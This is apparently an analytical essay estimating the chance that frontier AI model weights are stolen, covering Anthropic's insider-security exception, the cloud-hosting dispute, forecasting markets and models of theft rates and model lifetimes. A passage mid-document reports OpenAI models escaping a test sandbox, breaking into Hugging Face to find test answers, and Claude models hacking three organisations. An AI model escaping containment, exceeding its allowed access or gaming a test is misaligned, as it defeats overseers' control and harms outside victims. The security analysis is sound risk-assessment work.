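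Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed. He pointed out, nine days after the change and one day after Anthropic announced its first ASL-3 protections, that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exception covered. It might cover a large share of the technical staff if it included everyone who could work on the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface. He also doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against organised crime without being protected against its own insiders, since criminals typically break in by taking over an employee's account. He added that a model stolen for commercial reasons could still spread widely and reach people who wanted weapons. He suspected that Anthropic had changed the standard because it could not meet the old one, though he listed several ways it might have complied all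 along.

His point about criminals matters most for the arithmetic. Excluding a group from a security standard changes which thefts would break a promise, but it doesn't remove anyone's p from the sum. An engineer with standing access adds the same amount to the chance of theft whether or not the policy covers engineers. Part of that risk comes from outsiders who might steal the engineer's password.

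Anthropic has kept the exception, but it now gives a different reason. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that stopping sophisticated insiders would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the exception was still there in August, and Anthropic added that no other leading developer could stop such attackers either. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's advice to the industry is more demanding, recommending protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive and naming RAND's SL4.

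### Habryka's case against the cloud arrangement

The exception for insiders became more important in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, responded in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). He began from Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams, which he took to include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude was available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so he inferred that many ordinary data centres held copies of the weights. He argued that a senior executive could give a team practically unlimited access to the servers there, for instance by altering the entry logs or diverting a new copy to a different server. The team could then read the weights from the server's memory, because a server has to decrypt them to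 run the model.

Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, although he did not consider the arrangement especially reckless. He guessed a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 change addressed the concern. That is a weaker assurance than a yes, because a company can decline to promise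 protection against someone who would still succeed in stealing the weights.

A second member of Anthropic's staff also said at first that the May change put this threat out of scope, and doubted that executives at these companies would approve such a theft, at least given AI's capabilities at the time. Habryka objected that the exception would then have to treat other companies' employees as Anthropic's insiders. The policy's layout supports his objection, since Anthropic had put the definition in a footnote to the words "internal employees". The staff member pointed to a broader definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

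Later, the staff member gave a narrower reading. "Sophisticated insiders" had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and it was unclear even inside the company why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights". Permission to use the weights also does not necessarily let someone take them away. An authorised person may be unable to copy them to another machine, and unauthorised people who can log in to the same machine would probably find it quite difficult. The staff member believed that Anthropic was well protected against partners' employees who could touch the servers but had no authorisation, but said this was an impression and that someone else was responsible for the judgement.

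On this reading, Anthropic's promise to stop attackers covered most data-centre staff after all, so the dispute was about whether it could stop them. Another commenter thought that a competent cloud company's own design would stop them. Amazon built its Nitro servers to have "zero operator access", which means that no Amazon employee, however senior, can read a customer's data. The restriction is part of the hardware, and no master account overrides it. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. The commenter concluded that being able to walk up to a server does not give anyone access to what is on it.

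Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a very long history of breaking into it. He thought a "mildly sophisticated" team with such access to a typical rack running Claude could get the weights unencrypted. He cited Anthropic's paper on confidential computing, which describes what a data centre would need to withstand physical attack, and took its publication as a sign that existing data centres fell short.

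Each side's evidence concerned a different attack. The review of Nitro is good evidence that an Amazon administrator can't log in and copy the weights, but weaker evidence that the system would stop a team that removes a server and attaches probes to its memory. It also covers only one of the three companies. Habryka's inference from the confidential-computing paper is reasonable, but a company might publish such a paper after making some of the improvements. A critic in an earlier discussion had asked him which attack the existing protections would fail to stop, and noted that the same cloud companies hold top-secret data for the US government, but those government systems are separate from the commercial ones. In its February 2026 inventory, Anthropic listed a version of Claude for government users in Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, and its main models in the three companies' commercial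 services. Nobody in the dispute cited a physical test of a server running Claude, and Clinton could not publish the details that might have settled the matter.

### Who belongs in N

Habryka thought that the broad definition of a sophisticated insider covered about 2,000 to 3,000 people, but he and the people he asked had read the policy as covering 50 to 100. Later in the discussion he wrote that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and the motive to access the weights. He was unsure because he did not know whom Anthropic had authorised at the other companies. The staff member did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access, and expected most of the people who met the definition to be Anthropic employees.

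The table shows how much these counts matter if each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a theft. That rate is illustrative, as are the counts of 30 and 300, which stand for "tens" and "hundreds".

| Group | People | Chance of a theft in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity and motive, Habryka's lower figure | 30 | 3% |
| The exception as Habryka first read it | 100 | 9.5% |
| Opportunity and motive, Habryka's higher figure | 300 | 26% |
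| The exception with the broad definition | 3,000 | 95% |

The same company with the same servers can look fairly safe or almost certain to lose its weights, depending on whom we count. No single row is correct, because the groups have different kinds of access. A technician who replaces faulty parts has physical access to a server but may have no account on it. A cloud administrator may be able to manage the server remotely but not read its memory. An authorised engineer at Anthropic may never have visited the data centre. Each would have to steal the weights in a different way, so each group needs its own p.

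Suppose 3,000 people have only physical access. Each has a 1 in a million chance of causing a theft within the year, because they would need special equipment and a way around the guards. Another 300 have system access and a 1 in 100,000 chance each, and 30 have permission to handle the weights and a 1 in 10,000 chance each. Each group contributes 0.003 expected thefts a year, and the total chance of a theft is 0.9%. If all 3,330 people had the authorised staff's 1 in 10,000 chance, the total chance would be 28%.

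N is much smaller in Habryka's own scenario, where the units are the three companies. His attackers get past the guards and the logs because they have an executive's support. The technicians on the team would not be deciding independently to steal, and a company with 2,000 technicians would not be twice as likely to give the order as one with 1,000. His 6% already covers all three companies. If they are equally likely to try and decide independently, each has about a 2% chance of trying per year, and a fourth host would raise the total to about 8%. If the risk stayed at 6% a year, the chance of at least one attempt within five years would be 27%. The chance of a theft would be lower, because an attempt can fail.

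Even 6% may be too high. Another critic told Habryka that a theft like this would be a felony, and that the damage to Microsoft if it were caught would far exceed anything it could gain. Habryka replied that executives sometimes commit serious crimes under commercial pressure, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The Volkswagen case supports that claim, but it can't be used to estimate how often such crimes happen.

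### Servers that fail together

Counting replicas raises a similar problem. Suppose 10,000 servers each hold a replica, and each server has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing it to a thief. If the servers are independent, the expected number of thefts is one a year and the chance of at least one is 63%. But a cloud company's servers often have the same chips, software and administrators, so one event, such as the theft of an administrator's key or an order from an executive, can expose many of them at once. This is called a common-cause failure.

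Reliability engineers allow for such events with the beta-factor model, which they apply to backup equipment such as the spare pumps in a nuclear power station. They split each unit's chance of failure, p, into two parts. A fraction β of it comes from causes that strike all the units together, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that strike one unit alone. For N units, the chance of at least one failure is

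P = 1 − (1 − βp) × (1 − (1 − β)p)^N

and when p is small, this is very nearly

P ≈ 1 − e^(−p[β + (1 − β)N])

The expression in square brackets replaces N in the basic formula, so we can read it as the effective number of independent servers.

| Share of each server's risk that is common to all (β) | Effective number of servers | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 63% |
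| 90% | 1,001 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 101 | 1% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.01% |

A power station needs only one working pump, so it is in trouble only when all of them fail, and common causes make that more likely. If two pumps fail independently, each with a 1 in 100 chance, both fail 1 time in 10,000. With a β of just 10%, both fail about 1 time in 900. The owner of model weights is in the opposite position, because one stolen replica is as bad as 10,000. Clustering therefore lowers the chance of at least one theft, as it did for spies. When the risk is entirely shared, thieves steal the weights from all 10,000 servers in one year out of 10,000 and from none in the other years.

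The low totals in the table depend on keeping p at 1 in 10,000 while β rises. In the last row, this puts the chance of any shared failure, including a stolen key or a corrupt executive, at only 1 in 10,000 a year, which few security specialists would accept for a large cloud company. It would be a mistake to estimate p from thefts of individual servers, multiply it by a high β, and conclude that the weights are safe, because the rate of those thefts is no guide to how often someone steals an administrator's key.

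### Counting sites and operators

A better method is to estimate the probability of each shared event directly, at the level where it happens. In the following illustration, three cloud companies hold 10,000 replicas at 30 sites.

| What fails | Number | Yearly chance for each | Expected thefts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server alone | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| A whole site | 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03 |
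| A whole cloud company | 3 | 1 in 100 | 0.03 |
| Every replica everywhere | 1 | 1 in 50 | 0.02 |

The expected thefts add up to 0.09 a year, so the chance of at least one is 8.6%. Any particular server has a yearly risk of about 3.1%, nearly all of it from events that would expose many other servers too. If we put that 3.1% into the basic formula with 10,000 independent servers, the result would be a practically certain theft within the year.

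Doubling the number of servers at the same 30 sites raises the total risk from 8.6% to 9.5%. Spreading the original 10,000 servers over twice as many sites and cloud companies raises it to 13.9%. With these numbers, adding sites and operators with their own guards, keys and managers increases the risk far more than adding copies behind existing defences. The result would be different if weights were easy to steal from individual servers, but a developer that stores its weights in professional data centres has presumably dealt with that problem first.

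One weak operator can account for most of the risk. If two companies each have a 1% yearly risk of theft, adding a third at 1% brings the total to about 3%, but adding a third at 10% brings it to nearly 12%. Habryka suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, though he stressed that he was not confident of this. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect, partly because it is adding computing power from providers whose security is at different stages of development.

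### One flaw, many ways in

Concentrating the weights with fewer operators does not reduce the risk of the failures in the last row of the table, which expose every replica. A flaw in a widely used chip could cause such a failure, and so could the theft of one of Anthropic's own keys. Anthropic can reduce the risk from a stolen key with internal controls, such as two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, but those may not help against someone who reads the weights directly from a server's memory in another company's building.

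A shared flaw can also make the number of sites matter again, because some sites may take longer than others to repair it and an attacker needs only one that is late. Suppose a researcher announces a flaw in the chips that all 30 sites use, and each site has a 95% chance of repairing it before an attacker arrives. If the sites work independently, the chance that all of them finish in time is only 21%, which leaves a 79% chance that at least one is still vulnerable.

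The formula treats each operator's risk as fixed, but a determined attacker who fails at one cloud company can learn from the failure and try the next. If an attacker has a 10% chance of success at each of three companies and the outcomes are independent, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 27%. If the attacker's method either works everywhere or fails everywhere, the second and third attempts add nothing and the chance stays at 10%. The true figure probably lies between the two, because the companies build their servers differently but face the same attacker with the same skills. A failed attempt could also help the defenders if the company that detects it warns the others before the attacker reaches them.

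## Forecasts of weight theft by a given year

Forecasting sites ask users directly whether a theft will happen by a given date, so users don't have to estimate a separate probability for each person, server or cloud company. One such site is Metaculus, which also ran the question about OPT-175B. On another, Manifold, users bet play money called mana, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. Unlike the participants in Dean's workshop polls, these forecasters gain or lose points or mana once the answer is known.

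### What each question counts as a theft

The broadest question is whether anyone will steal or leak the weights of any system from a frontier AI lab (a developer of the most capable models) before 1 January 2030. Forecasters give their own probability and also guess the crowd's median. In October 2025, with seven forecasters, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* displayed 68% for the probability and 65% for the guessed median. These are probably medians of the seven answers, since the site displays crowd forecasts for other grouped questions in the same way. In December 2024, with six forecasters, the question's own page, Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system ...*, displayed 57% and 65%.

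Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce ...* is much narrower. It resolves Yes only if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack and believes the attacker stole the weights of a proprietary model. The attack must have happened after the question opened, around the end of 2023. A leak by a research partner, like LLaMA's, would not count, nor would a theft the company kept secret. On 9 May 2026 the market probability was 41%, with 36 traders.

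A stricter question, Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed ...*, stood at 50% for a theft before 2030. It requires a credible public accusation against a Russian actor, and the victim must have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Compared with the 68% for any theft or leak, 50% would mean that Russians carry out a theft and are publicly blamed for it in almost three-quarters of the futures in which weights are stolen or leaked. That is hard to believe, and the price carries almost no information because only three people had traded on the question.

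Metaculus also has a question about an incident in July 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

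On 9 September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 ...* gave a 7% chance that anyone would confirm that the models also took OpenAI weights out of the company. In its technical report, OpenAI describes no theft of weights but does not explicitly rule one out. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the research models in the family chiefly responsible, and six days later it found and shut down one more version. It moved the family's weights to restricted storage, removed the copies left in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

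Those steps kept a dangerous model out of use, so OpenAI had good reason to take them whether or not anyone had copied the weights. It is fair to ask whether the weights were copied, because the models gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. However, the models were looking for test answers, and copying their own weights would not have helped them find any. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

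### From a probability to a yearly rate

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as yearly rates. Rearranging the formula for a constant hazard rate, P = 1 − e^(−λT), gives

λ = −ln(1 − P) / T

where P is the forecast and T is the time left until the deadline, in years. Manifold's 41% in May had just under eight months to run, or 0.65 years, so λ is −ln(0.59) / 0.65, or about 0.8 a year.

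| Event | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability | Time left | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak from any frontier lab before 2030 | December 2024 | 6 | 57% | 5 years | 0.17 |
| Theft or leak from any frontier lab before 2030 | October 2025 | 7 | 68% | 4.2 years | 0.27 |
| Theft by cyberattack, announced by one of four labs before 2027 | May 2026 | 36 | 41% | 0.65 years | 0.8 |

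The 7% for the Hugging Face incident doesn't belong in the table because it is the chance that the models took weights in July, and that chance doesn't grow with time.

The other forecasts don't fit a single rate. Every announced theft is also a theft, so announced thefts should have the lower rate, but their rate is three times as high. At 0.8 a year from May 2026, the chance of an announced theft before 2030 would be 95%, well above the 68% that Metaculus showed for any theft or leak. At 0.27 a year, the chance of a theft or leak in the rest of 2026 would have been 16%, well below Manifold's 41% for an announced theft.

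Both forecasts could be right if most of the danger fell in 2026. To get from 41% at the end of 2026 to only 68% at the end of 2029, the rate would have to drop to about 0.2 a year at the start of 2027. That seems unlikely, because models are becoming more valuable and attackers more capable. The AI 2027 scenario, for example, places its theft in early 2027, just after the rate would have dropped.

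A simpler explanation is that few people are forecasting and each one has a lot of influence. One Manifold trader, apparently a bot, bet 78 mana on No and pushed the price from 43.3% to 39.6%, which lowered the implied rate from about 0.88 to 0.78 a year. The trader's own estimate was 18%, or 0.3 a year, which is close to the Metaculus rate. Another trader estimated about 25%, because an attacker has to succeed, the attacker has to take weights and not just code or data, and the lab then has to announce the theft.

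The Metaculus forecast rose from 57% to 68% in the ten months to October 2025, although no theft occurred. If the rate had stayed at 0.17 a year, the probability should have fallen to about 51%, because less time remained. The forecasters may have become more worried, but there were so few of them that one newcomer could also have moved the median.

These figures can be updated to early December 2026, since none of the four labs appears to have announced a theft of weights. At 0.8 a year, there was a 63% chance of no announcement between 9 May and 5 December, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against that rate. But at the same rate, the chance of an announcement in the 26 days left in the year is now less than 6%. At 0.27 a year, the chance of a theft or leak before 2030 is now about 56%.

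### What quiet years rule out

The Manifold question has covered four labs for about three years, which makes 12 company-years without an announced theft. Suppose for now that every theft becomes public and that each lab has the same hazard rate λ. The chance of seeing no theft in n company-years is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a quiet record at the usual 95% standard, we set that chance to 5%:

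e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, 12 company-years without a theft give a 95% upper bound of 3/12, so the record rules out only rates above 25% a year for each company. A company with a 25% rate would have a 92% chance of losing its weights within ten years, but the record is also compatible with a rate of 1% a year, which would give a 9.5% chance. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 company-years without a theft, or 75 years for the four labs.

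For the four labs together, the bound is one theft a year, which doesn't rule out even Manifold's 0.8. Comparing the two forecast rates is more useful. Three years without an announced theft would have had a 9% chance at 0.8 a year and a 44% chance at 0.27. The record therefore favours the lower rate by about five to one, if the rate was constant. Someone who thinks 2026 was far more dangerous than 2024 can discount the earlier years and keep a higher estimate.

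The count of zero also depends on the definition of theft. Including LLaMA and Miqu, the two leaks that RAND cited, would raise it to two in the nearly four years since the start of 2023. That is about 0.5 a year, roughly double the rate implied by the Metaculus forecast for "stolen or leaked" weights. Forecasters can reasonably expect a lower rate, because both models leaked from outsiders and developers now hand out fewer restricted copies.

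### Learning about an uncertain rate

The rule of three gives only an upper bound. To get an estimate, an analyst can start with a range of plausible rates and adjust it using the record, usually with a gamma–Poisson model. In this model, thefts occur at random at a constant but unknown rate, and the uncertainty about that rate follows a gamma distribution with parameters a and b and mean a/b.

The model is popular because updating it takes only addition. After k thefts in n company-years, a becomes a + k and b becomes b + n. The starting curve therefore works like an imaginary record of a thefts in b company-years, to which the analyst adds the real record. Averaging over all the possible rates gives the chance of at least one theft at a company in the next T years:

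P = 1 − (b / (b + T))^a

For example, a = 1 and b = 10 give an average rate of 10% a year. This starting curve is broad, with a 37% chance that the true rate is above 10% and a 10% chance that it is below 1%. Twelve company-years without a theft raise b to 22 and lower the average rate to 1/22, or 4.5% a year.

| Years ahead | Rate known to be 10% | Uncertain rate, average 10% | Uncertain rate after 12 quiet company-years |
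|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 39% | 33% | 19% |
| 10 | 63% | 50% | 31% |
| 30 | 95% | 75% | 58% |

Uncertainty about the rate barely changes the probability of theft over one year, but it lowers the 30-year probability from 95% to 75%. Updating on the record without thefts lowers it further, to 58%. Compounding the updated average rate of 4.5% would give 74%, which still overstates the long-run risk.

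Future years without a theft have the same effect. After ten more such years, b would rise to 32 and this company's chance of a theft in the following year would be 3%, even if its security had not improved.

How much the record should change someone's estimate depends on where they start. Someone who began with an average of 50% a year (a = 1, b = 2) should come down to about 7% after 12 quiet company-years, while someone who began with 1% (a = 1, b = 100) should come down only to 0.9%. The record is strong evidence against very high rates but almost no evidence on whether a low rate is right.

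One confirmed theft would change the estimate far more than another year without one. If a theft were added to the record of 12 company-years, the estimate in the illustration would double from 4.5% to 9.1%, and the four labs would then need five and a half years without another theft to bring it back to 4.5%.

The four labs will accumulate about 12.3 more company-years between early December 2026 and the start of 2030. If they share one unknown rate, the same model gives a chance of 12.3 / (22 + 12.3), or 36%, of at least one theft among them in that period. That is lower than the 56% from carrying the Metaculus rate forward, but the Metaculus question also covers leaks and other labs. The 36% also depends on the model's starting average of 10%, which is a guess.

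### Thefts that nobody announces

So far the arithmetic has assumed that every theft becomes public. But a company has to notice a theft before it can announce one, and it may then decide to say nothing. If d is the share of thefts that become publicly known, known thefts occur at a rate of dλ, and the upper bound becomes

λ ≈ 3 / (dn)

If companies notice 70% of thefts and disclose 70% of those, about half of all thefts become known. The 12 company-years then count as only six, and the bound doubles to 50% a year for each company. If only one theft in ten becomes known, the bound is 2.5 thefts a year for each company, which is so high that it rules out almost no one's estimate. In the gamma–Poisson illustration, halving the number of company-years counted raises the ten-year risk from 31% to 38%.

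Delays in disclosure also weaken the record. One of the Manifold traders pointed to a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum that became public only in 2024. If every theft took a year to become public, the most recent year of the record would contain no information. That would leave eight company-years and a bound of 37.5% a year, or 75% if only half of thefts ever became public.

The Hugging Face incident shows that an AI company can be slow to recognise a serious breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw a model getting forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. The models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to connect its models with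 the intrusion came three days later. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Anthropic found Claude models had hacked into three organisations, starting as early as April.

In the Hugging Face case, the outside victim had its own security team, which noticed the attack and made it public. A thief who copies weights from a developer's servers may leave no other victim, so often only the developer can discover the theft, and the developer has a commercial reason to keep quiet. The share of weight thefts that become known could therefore be well below the share for attacks that spread to other companies.

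Manifold's 0.8 a year is a rate of announcements rather than thefts, so an announcement this month about a theft in 2024 would count. If labs announce half of all thefts and the delays are short, 0.8 announcements a year would mean 1.6 thefts a year among the four labs, or 0.4 for each. That is above the 25% bound that applies if every theft becomes known, but below the 50% bound that applies if half do, so the absence of known thefts doesn't rule it out.

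The 7% for the Hugging Face incident is the chance that the models took weights multiplied by the chance that, if they did, someone confirms it before 2027. It therefore doesn't mean that forecasters were 93% sure OpenAI's weights weren't taken. If forecasters thought confirmation in time had a 50% chance, their 7% would imply a 14% chance that the models took weights.

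## How short model lifetimes change the calculation

Most forecasting questions about weight theft would resolve the same way whether the stolen model was the newest or two years old, even if anyone could download a better one for free by then. Often it matters more whether a model is stolen during its useful life, the period in which it is still better than what the thief could get without stealing. Developers now replace their best models every few months, so the chance of losing any one model while it is still useful is much smaller than the long-run totals suggest, though the chance of losing at least one of them over the long run stays the same.

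### Three models and a few operations

In a 2025 online exchange about AI 2027, a reader called it naive to assume that China could steal weights only once or twice. A commenter who had reviewed AI 2027 before its release replied that two thefts would take two-thirds of everything worth stealing, because the scenario has only three main models before December 2027, when the leading American company reaches SL5. The commenter added that AI advances so quickly in the scenario that a theft that takes months could happen only a few times before AI becomes very powerful.

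A short model lifetime limits N, the number of theft attempts. After the first theft in the scenario, the company closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, so copying another model would take more than three months. The attacker could complete at most three such operations, one after another, in the nine months from March to December 2027. If each had, for illustration, a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one more theft would be 49%. Ten years at the same pace would allow 40 operations and make a theft practically certain. The attacker could still raise N by running several operations at once.

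One of the scenario's authors said it had been a toss-up whether China would steal a second model. The scenario leaves out a second theft partly because China is only two or three months behind. A thief that close gains little from an operation that takes three months, because its own models are nearly as good by the time it has the file. More generally, if a model stays useful for a time L after it is finished, and the thief needs a time d from that point to steal it, the thief gets at most L − d of use from it.

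The commenter nevertheless guessed that China would probably have stolen the full weights again. Models were becoming smaller and easier to compress, which made a limit on outgoing data less effective.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Anthropic's release dates give a first estimate of a model's useful life. The table lists each model that was Anthropic's most capable generally available model at launch. The first two dates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and those from August 2025 to September 2026 come from Anthropic's *Release notes*. The 9 November launch date for Fable 5.2 is inferred from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, where the earliest retirement date for each active model is one year after its launch.

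| Model | Released | Days until the next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 84 |
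| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 69 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | – |

A model stays at the top of Anthropic's range for 62 days on average, but it is usually useful to a thief for longer. A thief who has Opus 4.6 doesn't lose anything when Anthropic launches Opus 4.7, because the new weights are secret too. The thief could pay to use the newer model, but Anthropic can monitor paying customers and cut them off. The improvements are also often small. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Opus 4.7 is less than one point ahead of Opus 4.6.

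A better measure is how long it takes before anyone can download an equally good model. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of simulated comparisons. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months.

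Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones.

More recent figures cover particular skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind in hacking ability. It also reports that in September open models were about seven months behind on a test of following furniture assembly. In July AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models.

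Individual models vary widely around these averages. In April 2026 the open model Kimi K2.6 scored above Claude Opus 4.5 on Epoch's index, so a thief who took Opus 4.5 on its release day would have had about five months' advantage. But an open version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from July 2025 scored about a point higher than Claude Opus 4.1, which came out 11 days later. By that measure, stealing Opus 4.1 would have given a thief no advantage, though the difference is well within the index's margin of error and Epoch's warning about public benchmarks applies here too.

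A thief with chips and skilled engineers could also train a similar model instead of stealing one, and this gets cheaper every year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continues, matching a model that cost $200 million would cost about $100 million after eight months, $71 million after a year and $25 million after two years. The saving from theft therefore shrinks gradually, with no clear end date. Added up over time, it equals a full saving that lasts 11.5 months (8 ÷ ln 2) and then stops, so a stolen model can reasonably be treated as having a useful life of about a year.

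### From a useful life to a probability

Suppose that thefts of a developer's newest model happen at random at a rate λ of 0.2 a year. This lies between the two rates implied by the Metaculus forecasts, which cover all frontier labs together, so it is probably high for a single developer. The chance of a theft within a useful life of L years is

P = 1 − e^(−λL)

If a model is useful for six months, λL is 0.1 and the chance of theft in that time is 9.5%. If it is useful for a year, the chance is 18%. The table gives the results for the different alternatives a thief might have.

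| What the thief could use instead | Useful life | Chance of a theft in time |
|---|---|---|
| Its own models, two to three months behind | 2.5 months | 4.1% |
| Open models, by Epoch's lenient test | 4 months | 6.4% |
| Open models, by Epoch's stricter test | 6 months | 9.5% |
| Open models, by private benchmarks | 9 months | 14% |
| A model it trains itself, as costs fall | 1 year | 18% |

These are chances for a single model. Over a longer period the developer has to protect a series of them. Suppose each model's useful life ends when the next one's begins. The developer gets through the whole period without a theft only if every model survives, so the chances multiply:

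e^(−λL₁) × e^(−λL₂) × … = e^(−λ(L₁ + L₂ + …)) = e^(−λT)

The chance of at least one theft depends only on the sum of the models' lifetimes, T, so replacing models more often over a given period spreads the same risk across more models without reducing it. Over five years the chance is 63%, whether the developer uses ten models for six months each (1 − 0.905¹⁰) or five models for a year each (1 − 0.819⁵). Over ten years it is 86%.

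Overlapping lifetimes don't change this total, as long as λ describes thefts from the whole company. If each launch added risk, for example because staff rushed to install new copies in partners' data centres, more frequent launches would increase λ.

The expression 1 − e^(−λL) also gives the chance that a thief now holds a model stolen within the last L years. This is true on any date at least L years after the developer starts, because the expected number of thefts in the preceding L years is always λL. With L at six months, the chance is 9.5% after one year, ten years or fifty years. The chance of ever having suffered a theft keeps rising, but the chance of a recent theft stays the same because old thefts leave the six-month window.

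Over ten years, the developer has an 86% chance of losing some model. On average, though, a thief would hold a model stolen within the past six months for only about 11 months of those ten years. Both figures come from the same λ. The 86% chance supports the claim that theft is very likely eventually, but the 11 months matter more to someone worried about a rival using a leading model.

However, a recently stolen model may already be old. Suppose free models catch up six months after each release. A thief who takes the newest model two months after its release then has four months of advantage left. If releases come every two months, the chance that a thief holds a model still within its useful life is about 8%, slightly less than 9.5%. If they come every six months, the chance is about 5%, because the newest model is often old when the thief takes it. Faster releases therefore help the thief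 if the useful life stays fixed. They help the developer only if progress is faster everywhere, which would also shorten the useful life.

### Thieves who stay inside

The calculation assumes that a thief takes one model and leaves, but intruders who keep their access can also take the next one. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo described the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019. The attackers, whom analysts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid a back door in updates to widely used software. The back door reached 18,000 organisations, and the attackers chose more than 200 of these for further attack. Their malware stayed inactive for about two weeks before contacting them for instructions, and they controlled each attack manually. By one estimate, they had about 14 months of undetected access.

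At one release every two months, a 14-month intrusion would cover about seven leading models. On Anthropic's actual dates, an intrusion that began in September 2025 would have covered eight, from Opus 4.1 to Fable 5.1. (This is an illustration, and nothing suggests that it happened.)

To adapt the formula, let λ be the rate at which intrusions begin and D the time each one lasts. If intruders can copy the newest model at any time while they are inside, they hold one taken within the last L years if an intrusion was under way at any point in that period. That means it began within the last L + D years, so

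P = 1 − e^(−λ(L + D))

With λ at 0.2, L at six months and D at 14 months, the chance is 28%, about three times the chance for single thefts. For an intruder who stays this long, the length of the intrusion matters more than the useful life of a model. Halving L to three months lowers the chance only to 25%.

The comparison depends on what the 0.2 measures. If it is the number of *models* stolen per year, and each intrusion steals seven models, a new intrusion begins every 35 years on average. The last column of the table uses that rate.

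| | Single thefts, 0.2 a year | 14-month intrusions, 0.2 a year | 14-month intrusions, 0.2 models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief holds a model taken in the past six months | 9.5% | 28% | 4.7% |
| At least one theft within five years | 63% | 63% | 13% |

Clustering lowers the chance of at least one theft in the last column, as it did when the same expected number of spies was concentrated in a few cases. But a company can't assume that thefts will be rare just because they cluster. If someone estimated 0.2 a year from how often a state could break in, that figure is the rate of intrusions, so the middle column applies.

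Stealing every model also gives the defender more chances to notice. If each theft carries an independent 10% risk of discovery, an intruder has only a 48% chance of stealing seven models undetected. A patient intruder might therefore ignore most releases and wait for one that is worth the risk. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that an attacker may have only "one chance" before the victim tightens security, though he would not be surprised if there were many.

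### Old models in storage

A model can stay in service long after its developer launches a better one. Anthropic kept Opus 4.1 on its own platforms for a year and Sonnet 4.5 for 14 months, although each was its best model for less than two months. In early December 2026 it listed 16 models as active and another two that it was phasing out but had not retired. Most of the models a thief could find on its servers are therefore older ones.

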